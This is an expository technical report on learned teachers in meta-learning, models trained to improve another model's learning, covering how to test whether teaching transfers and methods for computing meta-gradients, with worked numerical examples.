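# Learned teachers: training one model to improve another's learning, and whether the skill generalises

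## What a learned teacher is and what it would mean for teaching to generalise

A learned teacher is a machine-learning model that researchers train to improve how another model, the student, learns. They let the student learn under the teacher's influence, measure how well the student performs afterwards, and adjust the teacher to teach better in the next round. This is part of meta-learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to improve learning algorithms automatically. It is often unclear whether the teacher has acquired a skill that would help other students with other material, or a set of choices that happened to suit one student and one body of data.

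Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give a fairly simple case. They trained small language models to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, using votes from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Some of these votes are inconsistent and some come from bots. They also cover all kinds of questions, while the researchers wanted a model that judges answers about science, mathematics and coding. So they added a second model that gave each vote a weight, a number that sets how strongly the vote affects the language model's training. This second model was tiny, with 4,609 adjustable numbers. It took in a numerical summary of the question and the two answers and returned a weight of zero or more. After the language model had trained for a while on the weighted votes, the researchers tested it on a few thousand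 carefully checked science comparisons and used the result to compute which way to shift the 4,609 numbers.

The researchers then froze the weighting model. It had learned its weights alongside a language model of half a billion parameters, but the weights also helped models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. When the researchers expanded the dataset from 45,000 Arena votes to about 155,000, the weighting model weighted the new votes without further training, and the resulting language models again beat those trained on unweighted votes.

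Here the weighting model is the teacher and the language model is the student. The student's training is the inner loop, and the teacher's training is the outer loop. The outer objective is the measure of student performance that the teacher is trained to improve, in this case the error on the checked science comparisons.

### The two-level problem

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Gradient descent, the usual way to set them, starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. A training step moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction. With weighted examples, one step in its simplest form is

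$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\sum_i w_i\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta_k)$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for the student's parameters after $k$ steps, $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$, $\nabla$ for the gradient, $w_i$ for the weight that the teacher gives the example, and $\eta$ for the step size. A weight of zero removes an example, and a weight of two doubles its pull.

Example weights are only one thing a teacher might set. The general problem is

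$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta_K)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_{k+1}=U(\theta_k,a_k),\quad a_k=\pi_\phi(s_k),\quad k=0,\dots,K-1$$

The right-hand part is the inner loop. At step $k$ the teacher receives some information $s_k$, such as the next batch of examples or the student's recent scores. The teacher's rule $\pi_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, turns that information into a teaching move $a_k$. The student's update rule $U$ then changes the student's parameters from $\theta_k$ to $\theta_{k+1}$, and the inner loop stops after $K$ updates. The left-hand part is the outer loop, which searches for the $\phi$ that gives the finished student the highest score on the outer objective $J$. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over random factors, such as the student's starting parameters, and over the students and tasks researchers use to train the teacher.

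The teacher's parameters $\phi$ affect $J$ only through the student's $K$ updates, so training a teacher is harder and takes more compute than training an ordinary model.

Many students and many teachers learn by reinforcement. A reinforcement learner acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more of them. The policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action, usually by giving each possible action a probability. A reward is a number that follows an action, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. For a language model solving a mathematics problem, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the reward may be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

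The same terms describe the teacher. In *Learning to Teach* (2018), Fan, Tian and colleagues treated the student's current condition as the situation, a choice of training data as the action, and the student's later progress as the source of reward. One advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require computing a gradient through the student's learning. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) therefore proposes it as a way to improve any learning algorithm, including those to which gradient methods don't apply.

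### What a teacher can control

The teaching move $a_k$ can take many forms:

- the rewards that a reinforcement learner receives, for instance a bonus for an intermediate step towards a distant goal
- the learning targets, meaning the values towards which the student's update pulls its predictions
- the weight of each training example, or the plain choice of whether to use it
- new training data, such as practice problems that a language model writes
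- explanations, as in the work of the company Sakana AI, whose teacher receives a question together with its answer and earns reward when its explanation helps a student recover the solution
- the order of tasks, for instance from easy to hard

Some teachers combine several of these. In *Sherpa* (2026), the teacher tutors the student through dialogue, choosing each instruction after reading the student's last reply, and is rewarded in training for the student's improvement. Fan and colleagues' framework also lets a teacher choose the student's loss function, or the class of models the student may pick from.

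The choice of control limits which students a teacher can teach. Any student that trains on examples can use example weights, but only a reinforcement learner can use rewards, and only a student that processes language can use a written explanation.

### Two older meanings of "teacher"

In ordinary knowledge distillation, the student copies a stronger model. *KDFP* (2026) traces the technique to a 2006 paper by Bucilua and colleagues, who used a large model to generate data for a small one, and to a 2015 paper by Hinton and colleagues, who trained the student to match the large model's output probabilities. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) gives a general definition in which the teacher provides a target for each input and the student learns to approximate it. A teacher that classifies images might provide the target "70% cat, 20% lynx", which gives the student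 more information than the label "cat" alone.

The teacher in distillation stays fixed however badly the student turns out, so there is no outer loop. Distillation also needs a teacher that is good at the task, whereas a learned teacher need not be. The weighting model with 4,609 parameters, for example, could not answer a single chemistry question. The two can be combined. *MetaOPD* (2026) describes a distillation method in which a strong model supplies the targets and a separate network sets the weight of each token (a word or piece of a word). That network learns from the student's loss on validation data after a trial update. In this report's terms the weighting network is the learned teacher, although distillation researchers would call the strong model the teacher.

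Classical machine teaching instead assumes that the teacher already knows the learning goal. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, asked how such a teacher should design the training data. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard illustration. A learner must find a threshold between 0 and 1, where numbers below the threshold are labelled "negative" and numbers above it "positive". To locate the threshold to within 0.001, a learner that receives random labelled numbers needs on the order of 1,000 of them. A learner that chooses which numbers to have labelled can halve the interval each time and needs about 10. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples for any degree of precision, one just below the threshold and one just above.

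Zhu and colleagues also write teaching as a two-level problem:

$$\min_{D}\ \lVert\hat\theta(D)-\theta^{*}\rVert^{2}+c\,|D|$$

Here $\theta^{*}$ is the target model, $D$ the training set the teacher designs, $\hat\theta(D)$ the model the learner derives from it, $|D|$ the number of examples, and $c$ the cost of each one. Computing $\hat\theta(D)$ is the inner level of the problem, so designing $D$ requires knowledge of how the learner learns.

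Even a lesson with a single data point shows how much this matters. Suppose the true relation is $y=2x$. An ordinary least-squares learner that sees only the point (1, 2) infers the correct slope, 2. A ridge-regression learner, which adds a penalty on large slopes, infers a slope of 1 from the same point if the penalty has strength 1. To teach the ridge learner the correct slope, the teacher must show it a point off the line, such as (1, 4), from which the least-squares learner would infer a slope of 4. But a teacher who knows the penalty can use a simple formula to work out the right point for either learner.

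Fan and colleagues objected that knowing the target in advance is a strong assumption, which confines machine teaching to a few areas such as security. Zhu and colleagues allow a looser version, in which the teacher minimises the student's error on an evaluation set and does not need $\theta^{*}$. This is close to the two-level problem above, but machine teaching still searches for a data set $D$, while a learned teacher's training searches for the parameters $\phi$ of a rule. The rule can be reused on a student or a data set that did not exist when it was learned.

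### What "generalises" can mean

Researchers who report that a teacher generalises may mean any of several things, and evidence for one is not always evidence for another.

Student transfer means that the trained teacher helps students unlike those it was trained with. The new students may differ only in the random starting parameters of the same network, or they may differ in size, architecture or learning algorithm. Driss and colleagues varied the size. Fan and colleagues point out that the teacher must receive the same kind of information about every student, or it cannot apply its rule.

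Task transfer means that the teacher helps on data, environments or goals absent from its training, and it too comes in degrees. The extra Arena votes were probably the mildest test possible, because they were new examples from a familiar source and the goal stayed the same. There is no obvious reason why a rule that favours votes useful for judging science would help a student judge legal advice. In *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, Du, Li and Yang (2026) took a larger step by applying a data selector trained on one instruction data set to another. They tested the move from smaller to larger students separately.

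It also matters whether a teaching output or a teaching policy is carried over. A teaching output is a fixed product, such as a set of problems, that anyone can reuse without the teacher. A teaching policy is the teacher's rule for deciding what to do next. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to write practice problems for another. They tested the saved problems on new students and, separately, had the trained teacher write new problems.

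What a teacher produces can remain useful without the teacher and still suit only one student. In *Teaching the Harness*, Liu and Wu (2026) had a strong language model study a weaker one and write it a library of short procedures. The strong model worked from prompts and its parameters never changed, so it is not a learned teacher in the strict sense. The saved libraries still gave average gains of up to 11.1 percentage points when the strong model was no longer involved. But when two students exchanged libraries, each did better with its own. As with the two regression learners, the lesson was specific to the student, while the method of working out a lesson applied to both. A lesson can also work for many students when the method behind it does not generalise. A good exercise book helps many pupils, but that is weak evidence that its author could write another for a different subject.

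*Teaching to Learn* (Çelikok, Murena and Kaski, 2023) addresses a different goal, which is making the student better at learning. Its example is a software assistant that helps a person choose variables for a statistical model. The person doesn't know to avoid including two variables that carry nearly the same information. If the assistant withholds such variables without explaining why, the current model is good, but the person is just as likely to go wrong on the next data set. Explaining the problem improves the person's later, unassisted work. A teacher could pass every test of student and task transfer and still leave each of its students dependent on it.

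### What a convincing test needs

A test of transfer needs a fresh student, one that took no part in the teacher's training. Otherwise the student's score may reflect what it learned during that training. The final test data must also be separate from the data used for the outer objective. Driss and colleagues used 6,796 science comparisons to train the weights and a separate 6,796 for the test.

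When the teacher is a language model, an untrained copy of it is perhaps the most informative control, because such a model can often write useful exercises before any outer loop has run. Sundaram and colleagues included this control and found that, on the benchmarks used to train the teacher, the trained teacher's problems helped students more reliably than the untrained copy's. On a held-out benchmark, the two groups' learning curves overlapped more. A comparison with no teacher could not have separated the outer loop's effect from help that the original model could already give.

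Another comparison is with simple heuristics, such as random selection, an easy-to-hard order or a hand-designed score, which can achieve a good part of the apparent gain. Driss and colleagues' learned weights cut the loss on the science test by 15% relative to unweighted training, but the resulting loss of 0.578 was about 7% lower than the 0.619 reached by the best of three existing scoring methods. Sometimes there is no gain even over using all the data, as Du, Zhao and Li (2026) found in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* for a selection network trained in the plain way on raw images.

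The teacher also uses target data through the outer objective, so the rival method should get the same amount. Driss and colleagues tested this with fixed budgets of science comparisons. At every budget, reserving 250 comparisons for the teacher and adding the rest to the student's ordinary training gave a lower test loss than adding all of them to the student's training.

Equal compute is harder to arrange because training the teacher involves training many students, and all of that compute has to be counted. When Driss and colleagues compared loss against total compute, learned weights gave the lowest loss for the compute used once the outer loop had run the student's full training at least four times. The same compute could instead be used to train the student for longer or to train a larger one. Sundaram and colleagues gave students without a teacher four times the usual compute, which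 recovered less than a third of the gain from the saved problems. This is useful evidence, but a fixed multiple of the student's compute is not the same as the teacher's full compute.

If training a teacher takes $C$ units of compute and reusing it saves $s$ units on each later student, the savings equal the training compute after $C/s$ students, provided that the teacher works on them without retraining.

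## How a teacher is trained through its student's learning

Much of the computation in training a teacher goes into working out how a small change to its parameters $\phi$ would change the finished student. The exact answer is the meta-gradient, the derivative of the outer objective with respect to the teacher's parameters, taken through the student's updates. Researchers can compute it exactly, approximate it, or estimate it from trial runs without differentiating the student's training. The choice of method affects the amount of computation and the kind of error, and it limits which students and teaching actions are possible.

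In this section the outer objective is a validation loss $V$, the student's error on data not used in the inner loop. A lower $V$ is better, so each update moves the teacher's parameters against the meta-gradient.

### One student update

Suppose the student takes a single weighted training step, from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, and the teacher sets the weights $w_i(\phi)$. The weights affect the student's new parameters, and these affect the validation loss. The chain rule multiplies the rates of change along this path:

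$$\frac{dV}{d\phi}=\nabla V(\theta_1)^{\top}\frac{d\theta_1}{d\phi}=-\eta\sum_i\big[\nabla V(\theta_1)^{\top}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_0)\big]\frac{dw_i}{d\phi}$$

The bracket is positive when a step that lowers the loss on example $i$ also lowers the validation loss. Moving $\phi$ against the meta-gradient therefore tends to raise the weights of such examples and lower the weights of examples whose steps raise the validation loss.

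A student with a single parameter $\theta$, starting at 0, is enough to show the calculation. Its loss on a target $y$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$, so the gradient is $\theta-y$, and the step size is 0.5. The two training examples have targets 1 and −1, and the validation target is 1. The teacher also has a single parameter, $\phi$. It gives the example with target 1 the weight $w=\text{sigmoid}(\phi)=1/(1+e^{-\phi})$ and the other example the weight $1-w$.

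At $\phi=0$ both weights are 0.5. The two examples pull equally hard in opposite directions, so the student stays at 0 and the validation loss is 0.5. For other weights, the step takes the student to $\theta_1=w-0.5$. The meta-gradient is then the product of three rates:

- the validation loss changes by $\theta_1-1=-1$ per unit of $\theta_1$
- $\theta_1$ changes by 1 per unit of $w$
- $w$ changes by $w(1-w)=0.25$ per unit of $\phi$

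The product is −0.25, so the teacher should raise $\phi$. Raising $\phi$ to 1 increases the weight of the helpful example to 0.731, moves the student to 0.231 and cuts the validation loss from 0.5 to about 0.296.

Trial and error gives nearly the same answer. The loss after training is about 0.296 with $\phi=1$ and about 0.758 with $\phi=-1$, so the slope between these points is $(0.296-0.758)/2\approx-0.231$. This took two short training runs and no derivatives of the student's learning. But testing parameters one at a time requires two runs per parameter, which is impractical for a teacher with millions of parameters.

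### Several updates

Real students take many steps, and each step starts where the last one ended. Let $L(\theta,\phi)=\sum_i w_i(\phi)\ell_i(\theta)$ be the weighted training loss, and let $G_k=d\theta_k/d\phi$ be the teacher's accumulated influence on the student after $k$ steps. Differentiating the student's update gives

$$G_{k+1}=(I-\eta H_k)\,G_k-\eta M_k,\qquad H_k=\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\theta^2},\quad M_k=\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi}$$

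with $G_0=0$ and $I$ the identity matrix. Both $H_k$ and $M_k$ contain second derivatives, because the student's update already contains a first derivative. The mixed derivatives $M_k$ give the teacher's direct effect on the gradient at step $k$. The Hessian $H_k$ describes how the gradient changes as the student's own parameters change. It appears because a student that arrives at step $k$ with different parameters will also get a different gradient there. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, derive the same recurrence for optimisers such as Adam, which keep running averages of past gradients alongside the parameters.

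In the example, $H=1$, and $M=-0.5$ at $\phi=0$. The meta-gradient is −0.25 after one student update, −0.375 after two and −0.4375 after three, and it approaches −0.5 as training continues. This limit is a useful benchmark for the approximations below.

There are two ways to compute the recurrence. Forward mode carries $G_k$ along during training and needs no record of earlier steps, but $G_k$ has one entry for every pair of a student parameter and a teacher parameter. For a student of half a billion parameters and a teacher of only 4,609, that is about 2.3 trillion entries. Reverse mode starts at the end of training and works backwards:

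$$a_K=\nabla V(\theta_K),\qquad a_k=(I-\eta H_k)\,a_{k+1},\qquad \frac{dV}{d\phi}=-\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}M_k^{\top}a_{k+1}$$

Reverse mode suits teachers with many parameters because the vector $a_k$ is only as large as the student. This method, called unrolling, backpropagates through the student's successive updates as though they were layers of one very deep network.

The disadvantage is that memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Computing $H_k$ and $M_k$ requires the student's parameters from step $k$, and a naive program also keeps every intermediate result from each step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, note that even a toy classifier of handwritten digits would need terabytes this way. Saving only the state at each step and recomputing the rest greatly reduces the memory needed. But each saved state of a student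 with a billion parameters still takes about 12 gigabytes if each parameter and each of Adam's two running averages uses four bytes, so 1,000 steps take 12 terabytes.

Long unrolls can also be numerically unstable. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by $I-\eta H_k$ at every step. If this stretches the gradient by 1% in the same direction each time, its component in that direction grows by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

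### Truncated unrolling and short-horizon bias

The usual remedy is to unroll only a few steps. The student trains for a short window, then the program measures the validation loss, backpropagates to the start of the window, and updates the teacher's parameters. The next window begins from the student's current state. Memory use depends on the window's length, and the teacher gets frequent updates.

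The result is biased because it leaves out everything the teacher did before the window and everything that happens after it. In the one-parameter example the bias is harmless, because a one-step window gives −0.25 instead of −0.5, which is half the size but has the right sign. In real training, many choices help at first and hurt later, and for these the sign can be wrong as well as the size.

*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic demonstration of this bias. They tuned a student's learning rate (its step size) and momentum (how much of each step carries over into the next) on a noisy loss surface with 1,000 dimensions, some steeply curved and some nearly flat. Noise makes the student bounce around in the steep directions, so cutting the learning rate lowers the loss immediately, but it also nearly stops progress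 along the flat directions. After 250 steps, a schedule optimised only for the next step had a loss of 63.86. The best fixed settings reached 42.19, and a schedule optimised for the loss at step 250 reached 4.25.

They found the same pattern when they trained a small network on handwritten digits. At step 20,000, the training loss with a learning-rate schedule tuned for the loss after 100 steps was more than 1,000 times that with a schedule tuned for 20,000 steps. The gap in classification errors was smaller, but the network with the 100-step schedule was still severely undertrained. Tests of transfer to new students and tasks can miss this failure to generalise, since the student and the data stayed the same and only the length of training changed.

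In theory, the bias disappears if the gradients have no noise or the loss surface curves equally in every direction. But when Wu and colleagues removed the noise from the lookahead by reusing one batch of data, the learning rates became far too large and training became unstable.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to teachers that choose data. Such a teacher could favour examples that help the student immediately over harder ones that help later. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) chose windows of two updates in *DataRater* after finding very similar results with up to eight, but even eight updates are a tiny part of a language model's training.

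### Making exact unrolling cheaper

Two methods from 2025 compute exact meta-gradients with less memory. MixFlow-MG, by Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reduces the memory needed for each student step, and REPLAY, by Engstrom and colleagues, reduces the number of steps a program must store.

The backward pass needs only the Hessian's product with the vector $a_{k+1}$, not the full Hessian. Standard software computes this product by backpropagating through the gradient calculation, which is itself a backpropagation, and stores the intermediate results of both. MixFlow-MG instead uses the Hessian's symmetry, which makes the product equal to the rate at which the gradient changes as the student's parameters move in the direction $a_{k+1}$. A program can track that rate while it computes the gradient and discard intermediate results as it goes. The meta-gradient is the same, and the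 change takes a few lines of code.

Kemaev and colleagues tested this on three two-level problems, including example weighting, with language models of 57 to 306 million parameters as students and unrolls of two, four or eight steps. Memory use fell by about 75% or more in 80% of configurations. Training was faster by 12% in the median case and 25% at best. For models from 44 million to 16 billion parameters, the memory saving grew with model size and levelled off at about 10-fold on graphics processors and 23- to 25-fold on Google's own chips.

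These figures cover only the working memory within a student step, and the memory for states saved between steps still grows with the length of the unroll. At a billion parameters and above, the standard program needed more than ten times the memory of any available device, so the ratios at those sizes presumably compare memory requirements rather than completed runs. The benchmarks measured memory and speed, not whether the resulting teachers taught well.

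REPLAY reduces the number of states that must be stored. If training is deterministic, with the same data order and the same random numbers each time, a program can recreate any past state by rerunning training from an earlier one. REPLAY divides the run into $b$ segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment, divides that into $b$ smaller segments, and continues until it holds $b$ consecutive states. It backpropagates through these, deletes them, and moves to the preceding segment. For $K$ steps it stores about $b\log_bK$ states and runs the equivalent of $1+\log_bK$ trainings. With $K=3{,}125$ and $b=5$, it stores 25 states and runs as many student steps as six trainings. For the billion-parameter student above, storage would fall from about 38 terabytes to 300 gigabytes.

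Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to models of up to 2 billion parameters. In their largest data-selection test, they trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, for 3,125 batches, and used the sign of each example's meta-gradient to decide whether to add or remove copies of it. This beat the best earlier selection method by about as much as that method beat random selection. But the example weights entered the calculation only at step 2,800, so the derivative had to pass through only about the last 325 steps.

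Exact meta-gradients were also used to select data for fine-tuning the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma. Accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher on a reasoning benchmark and 1.3 points higher on a knowledge benchmark than with training on all the data. The method adjusted a count for each of 270,679 examples to lower the loss on 23 target questions for the reasoning benchmark and 57 for the knowledge benchmark, and there were signs of overfitting. The resulting counts are a teaching output with no rule for judging new examples, so exact meta-gradients alone do not produce a teaching policy.

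### When an exact meta-gradient is useless

An exact derivative helps only if it still roughly holds after the teacher's parameters have moved. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training procedures often gave infinite meta-gradients, or finite ones that were little help, because the validation loss was too jagged a function of the teacher's choices.

A test that needs little compute can measure how smooth the student's training procedure is. The student is trained three times: with no change to the teacher's choices, with a small change in a random direction, and with twice that change. If the procedure is smooth, each of the student's parameters should move the same way from the first run to the second as from the second to the third. The score is the average agreement, from −1 to 1, with more weight on parameters that move further. Student training procedures with higher scores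 were much easier to optimise with meta-gradients.

Making an image classifier wider, scaling down its final output and placing the normalisation layers before the nonlinear ones improved its smoothness score. The smoothest training procedures were nearly as accurate as the best. A researcher may therefore have to train the teacher with a modified student, in which case it matters whether the lessons also work on an unmodified one.

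In one experiment, Engstrom and colleagues optimised 1,000 of 40,000 training images to make a student classifier less accurate. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78% with the smooth training procedure and from 92.8% to 82.6% with a standard one. Most of the harm carried over to the standard procedure, but helpful lessons may not transfer equally well.

Backpropagating through a backward pass also takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass, and much of the software that speeds up normal training does not support it.

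### Implicit differentiation

Implicit differentiation ignores the path of training and looks only at its end. Suppose the student has reached a minimum $\theta^*$ of its training loss, where the gradient is zero. If the teacher's parameters change slightly, the minimum moves to a place where the gradient is zero again. Setting the total change in the gradient to zero gives $H\,d\theta^*/d\phi+M=0$, and so

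$$\frac{dV}{d\phi}=-\nabla V(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}M$$

In the example this gives $-(-1)(1)(-0.5)=-0.5$, exactly the long-training value. Memory no longer depends on how many steps the student took.

The difficulty is the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$. For a student with $n$ parameters, $H$ has $n^2$ entries and inverting it takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, replaced the inverse with the first terms of a series:

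$$H^{-1}=\eta\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(I-\eta H)^j$$

Each term of the series requires one more Hessian-vector product. In the example, one term gives a meta-gradient of −0.25 and two terms give −0.375, the same values as unrolling one and two steps. Lorraine and colleagues showed that this match holds generally at a minimum of the training loss, so cutting the series short there has the same effect as truncating the unroll. They used the method to tune millions of settings for networks with millions of weights, using a few times the memory and compute of ordinary training.

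The method requires the student to be at a minimum, the Hessian to be invertible there, and $\eta$ to be small enough for the series to converge. *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023) describes both this series and its main alternative, the conjugate gradient method, as potentially unstable. Language models usually stop training well before any minimum, and Engstrom and colleagues point out that the formula is not guaranteed to be correct for them.

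The formula also restricts what a teacher can control. Only changes to the training loss move the minimum, so implicit differentiation cannot tune a learning rate. It also seems a poor fit for a teacher that orders tasks, because the order affects the path to a given minimum but not where that minimum is.

### Penalty methods

Penalty methods avoid second derivatives by turning the two-level problem into a single one. Du and colleagues describe the version behind ScaleBiO, a data-weighting method for language models:

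$$\min_{\phi,\theta}\ V(\theta)+\alpha\Big[L(\theta,\phi)-\min_u L(u,\phi)\Big]$$

Here $u$ is a second copy of the student that learns only from the weighted training data, while the main student $\theta$ also learns from the validation data. The bracketed term is how far $\theta$'s training loss exceeds the best achievable, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on that excess. As $\alpha$ grows, $\theta$ has to be a model that the weighted training data alone could have produced, which is the original requirement.

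When the teacher sets example weights $w_i$, the derivative with respect to its parameters $\phi$ is $\alpha\sum_i\frac{dw_i}{d\phi}[\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_i(u)]$. Computing it requires only the two students' losses and an ordinary gradient through the teacher. An example gains weight if the student that also learned from validation data does better on it than the other student.

In the worked example, once both students have finished training, the estimate is $-0.5\,\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. This gives −0.25 for $\alpha=1$ and −0.45 for $\alpha=9$, against a true value of −0.5. A larger $\alpha$ reduces the bias, but it also brings the two students closer together, so the estimate multiplies a small difference between losses, along with any noise in them, by a large number.

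Du and colleagues count the backward passes through the language model for each teacher update. Unrolling a single step with an approximate second derivative takes three. ScaleBiO takes two, and has to hold two copies of the model in memory during training. A further simplification called SEAL drops the second copy and takes one pass, with a noticeable loss of performance.

### Evolution strategies

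Evolution strategies extend the trial-and-error estimate from the worked example to many parameters at once. Each trial adds random noise to all of the teacher's parameters, trains a student and records the loss. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, give the common form with mirrored pairs:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N/2}\epsilon_i\big[V(\phi+\epsilon_i)-V(\phi-\epsilon_i)\big]$$

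$V(\phi)$ is the loss of a student trained by a teacher with parameters $\phi$, each $\epsilon_i$ is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $N$ is the number of students. If a perturbation lowers the loss and its negative raises it, the estimate favours moving $\phi$ in the direction of the perturbation.

For the one-parameter teacher with $\sigma=1$, a draw of 1 reproduces the earlier estimate of −0.231. A draw of 2 gives −0.762 and a draw of 0.5 gives −0.061, so a usable estimate requires averaging many draws. The average converges to about −0.207 rather than the exact slope of −0.25, because evolution strategies estimate the slope of a blurred version of the loss. On a jagged loss surface, the blur helps because it averages over the small cliffs that make exact meta-gradients useless.

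The method works even if the student's training contains steps that have no derivative, or if the outer objective changes in jumps, as accuracy does. Each trial needs only enough memory to train one student, and the trials can run in parallel. But every teacher update requires $N$ training runs, and the noise generally gets worse as the teacher gets larger.

Researchers often shorten the runs to save compute, which brings back short-horizon bias. Vicol and colleagues' persistent version removes this bias. Each of the $N$ students continues from where it stopped instead of restarting, and the program keeps a running total of the perturbations that have affected that student. It multiplies the student's latest loss by this total, so the estimate includes the effects of early perturbations on later losses. A small error remains if the teacher's parameters change during the students' training.

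In reinforcement learning, evolution may work better than unrolling despite its noise. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that evolution often finds better learning algorithms than meta-gradients do. It also says that meta-gradients in this field are usually biased because researchers truncate them.

### Reinforcement learning with the student's result as reward

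Evolution strategies add noise to the teacher's parameters. Reinforcement learning uses randomness in the teacher's moves instead. The teacher samples a move, the student trains, and the teacher's reward $R$ depends on the student's result. A standard estimate of how to raise the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_k\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a_k\mid s_k)\Big]$$

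where $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward of recent attempts. Moves that led to above-average results become more likely, and the others become less likely.

Suppose the one-parameter teacher picks a single example instead of weighting both, and picks the one with target 1 with probability sigmoid($\phi$). At $\phi=0$ it is equally likely to pick either. If it picks target 1, the student moves to 0.5 and the validation loss is 0.125. If it picks target −1, the student moves to −0.5 and the loss is 1.125. With the negative loss as reward and no baseline, the gradient estimate is −0.0625 from the first choice and 0.5625 from the second. The average is 0.25, so $\phi$ should increase, but the estimate from the first choice would decrease it. With the average reward of −0.625 as the baseline, both choices give 0.25. In larger problems, a baseline reduces the noise but doesn't remove it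 completely.

This approach is especially useful when the teacher writes text. Words are discrete, so we can't differentiate with respect to small changes in a practice problem, but the probability that a language model assigns to what it wrote is easy to compute. Sundaram and colleagues trained their problem-writing teacher this way, with student training runs nested inside the teacher's reinforcement learning.

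A measured-progress reward equals the student's actual improvement on a real target task. Computing each reward takes at least one student training run, and the result does not show which of the teacher's many actions helped. Many researchers avoid most of this computation by using a proxy reward, such as a problem's estimated difficulty. But the teacher then learns to produce whatever scores well on the proxy, which may not help the student. Measured progress has a milder version of the same problem if the student trains only briefly before the measurement.

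### Bilevel reinforcement learning without Hessians

In some systems the student is the reinforcement learner and the teacher sets its rewards. The outer objective then depends on how the trained student behaves. For instance, the teacher might be a model of human preferences, which researchers judge by comparing the trained student's behaviour with people's choices. Implicit differentiation applies in principle, but it again requires an inverse Hessian.

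Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, avoid this with a known formula for the best policy. ("Hypergradient" is another word for meta-gradient.) They assume that the student's objective includes an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping its actions varied. The best unrestricted policy then satisfies

$$\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{q(s,a)-v(s)}{\tau}$$

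where $q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $v(s)$ is the value of the situation itself, and $\tau$ is the strength of the bonus. Differentiating both sides with respect to the teacher's parameters shows how the best policy responds to a change in rewards. The derivative of $q$ is the expected sum of the *changes* in reward from that point on, with later changes counting for less. The student's designers can therefore estimate it with an ordinary value-learning algorithm that takes the derivative of the reward in place of the reward.

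A choice between two actions, with rewards $\phi$ and 0 and $\tau=1$, shows why no Hessian is necessary. The best policy picks the first action with probability sigmoid($\phi$). Differentiating this formula gives the probability's rate of change with respect to $\phi$, which is 0.25 at $\phi=0$, without any training.

Saxena and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches a point where the outer objective is nearly flat. The number of samples it needs grows roughly as $\epsilon^{-2}$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance for the squared meta-gradient. The best earlier result, for a penalty method from 2025, was $\epsilon^{-3}$. Making the tolerance ten times as strict therefore takes about 100 times as many samples instead of 1,000. The new algorithm needs fewer samples because it avoids the trade-off between bias and noise that a penalty introduces.

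The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The student's network can come close to the ideal policy. Any mismatch leaves an error that more samples cannot remove.
- Rewards and the logarithms of action probabilities are bounded, and the policy, values and rewards change smoothly with their parameters.
- The student's gradient is large whenever its return is far below the best possible, so it cannot get stuck. This is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, and the earlier penalty method needed a version of it that involved the outer objective as well.
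- The student's optimum is isolated from others nearby and shifts smoothly when the rewards change. This part of the proof requires an invertible Hessian, even though the algorithm never computes one.

The condition on the student's gradient is probably the hardest to meet in practice. If a task has a single distant reward, a student early in training almost never reaches it and so gets almost no gradient, however poor its policy. These are also the tasks where a student most needs a teacher's intermediate rewards.

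### What each method requires

The table compares the methods by what they need from the student and the outer objective. "Differentiable" means that small changes in the student's parameters produce small, computable changes in the result.

| Method | Requirements for the student | Requirements for the outer objective | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full unrolling | Differentiable updates that respond smoothly to the teacher; saved or exactly repeatable states | Differentiable | Unstable derivatives over long runs |
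| Truncated unrolling | Differentiable updates within a short window | Differentiable and informative after a few steps | Short-horizon bias |
| Implicit differentiation | Training that reaches a minimum with an invertible Hessian; a teacher that acts through the training loss | Differentiable | Unfinished training and an approximate inverse |
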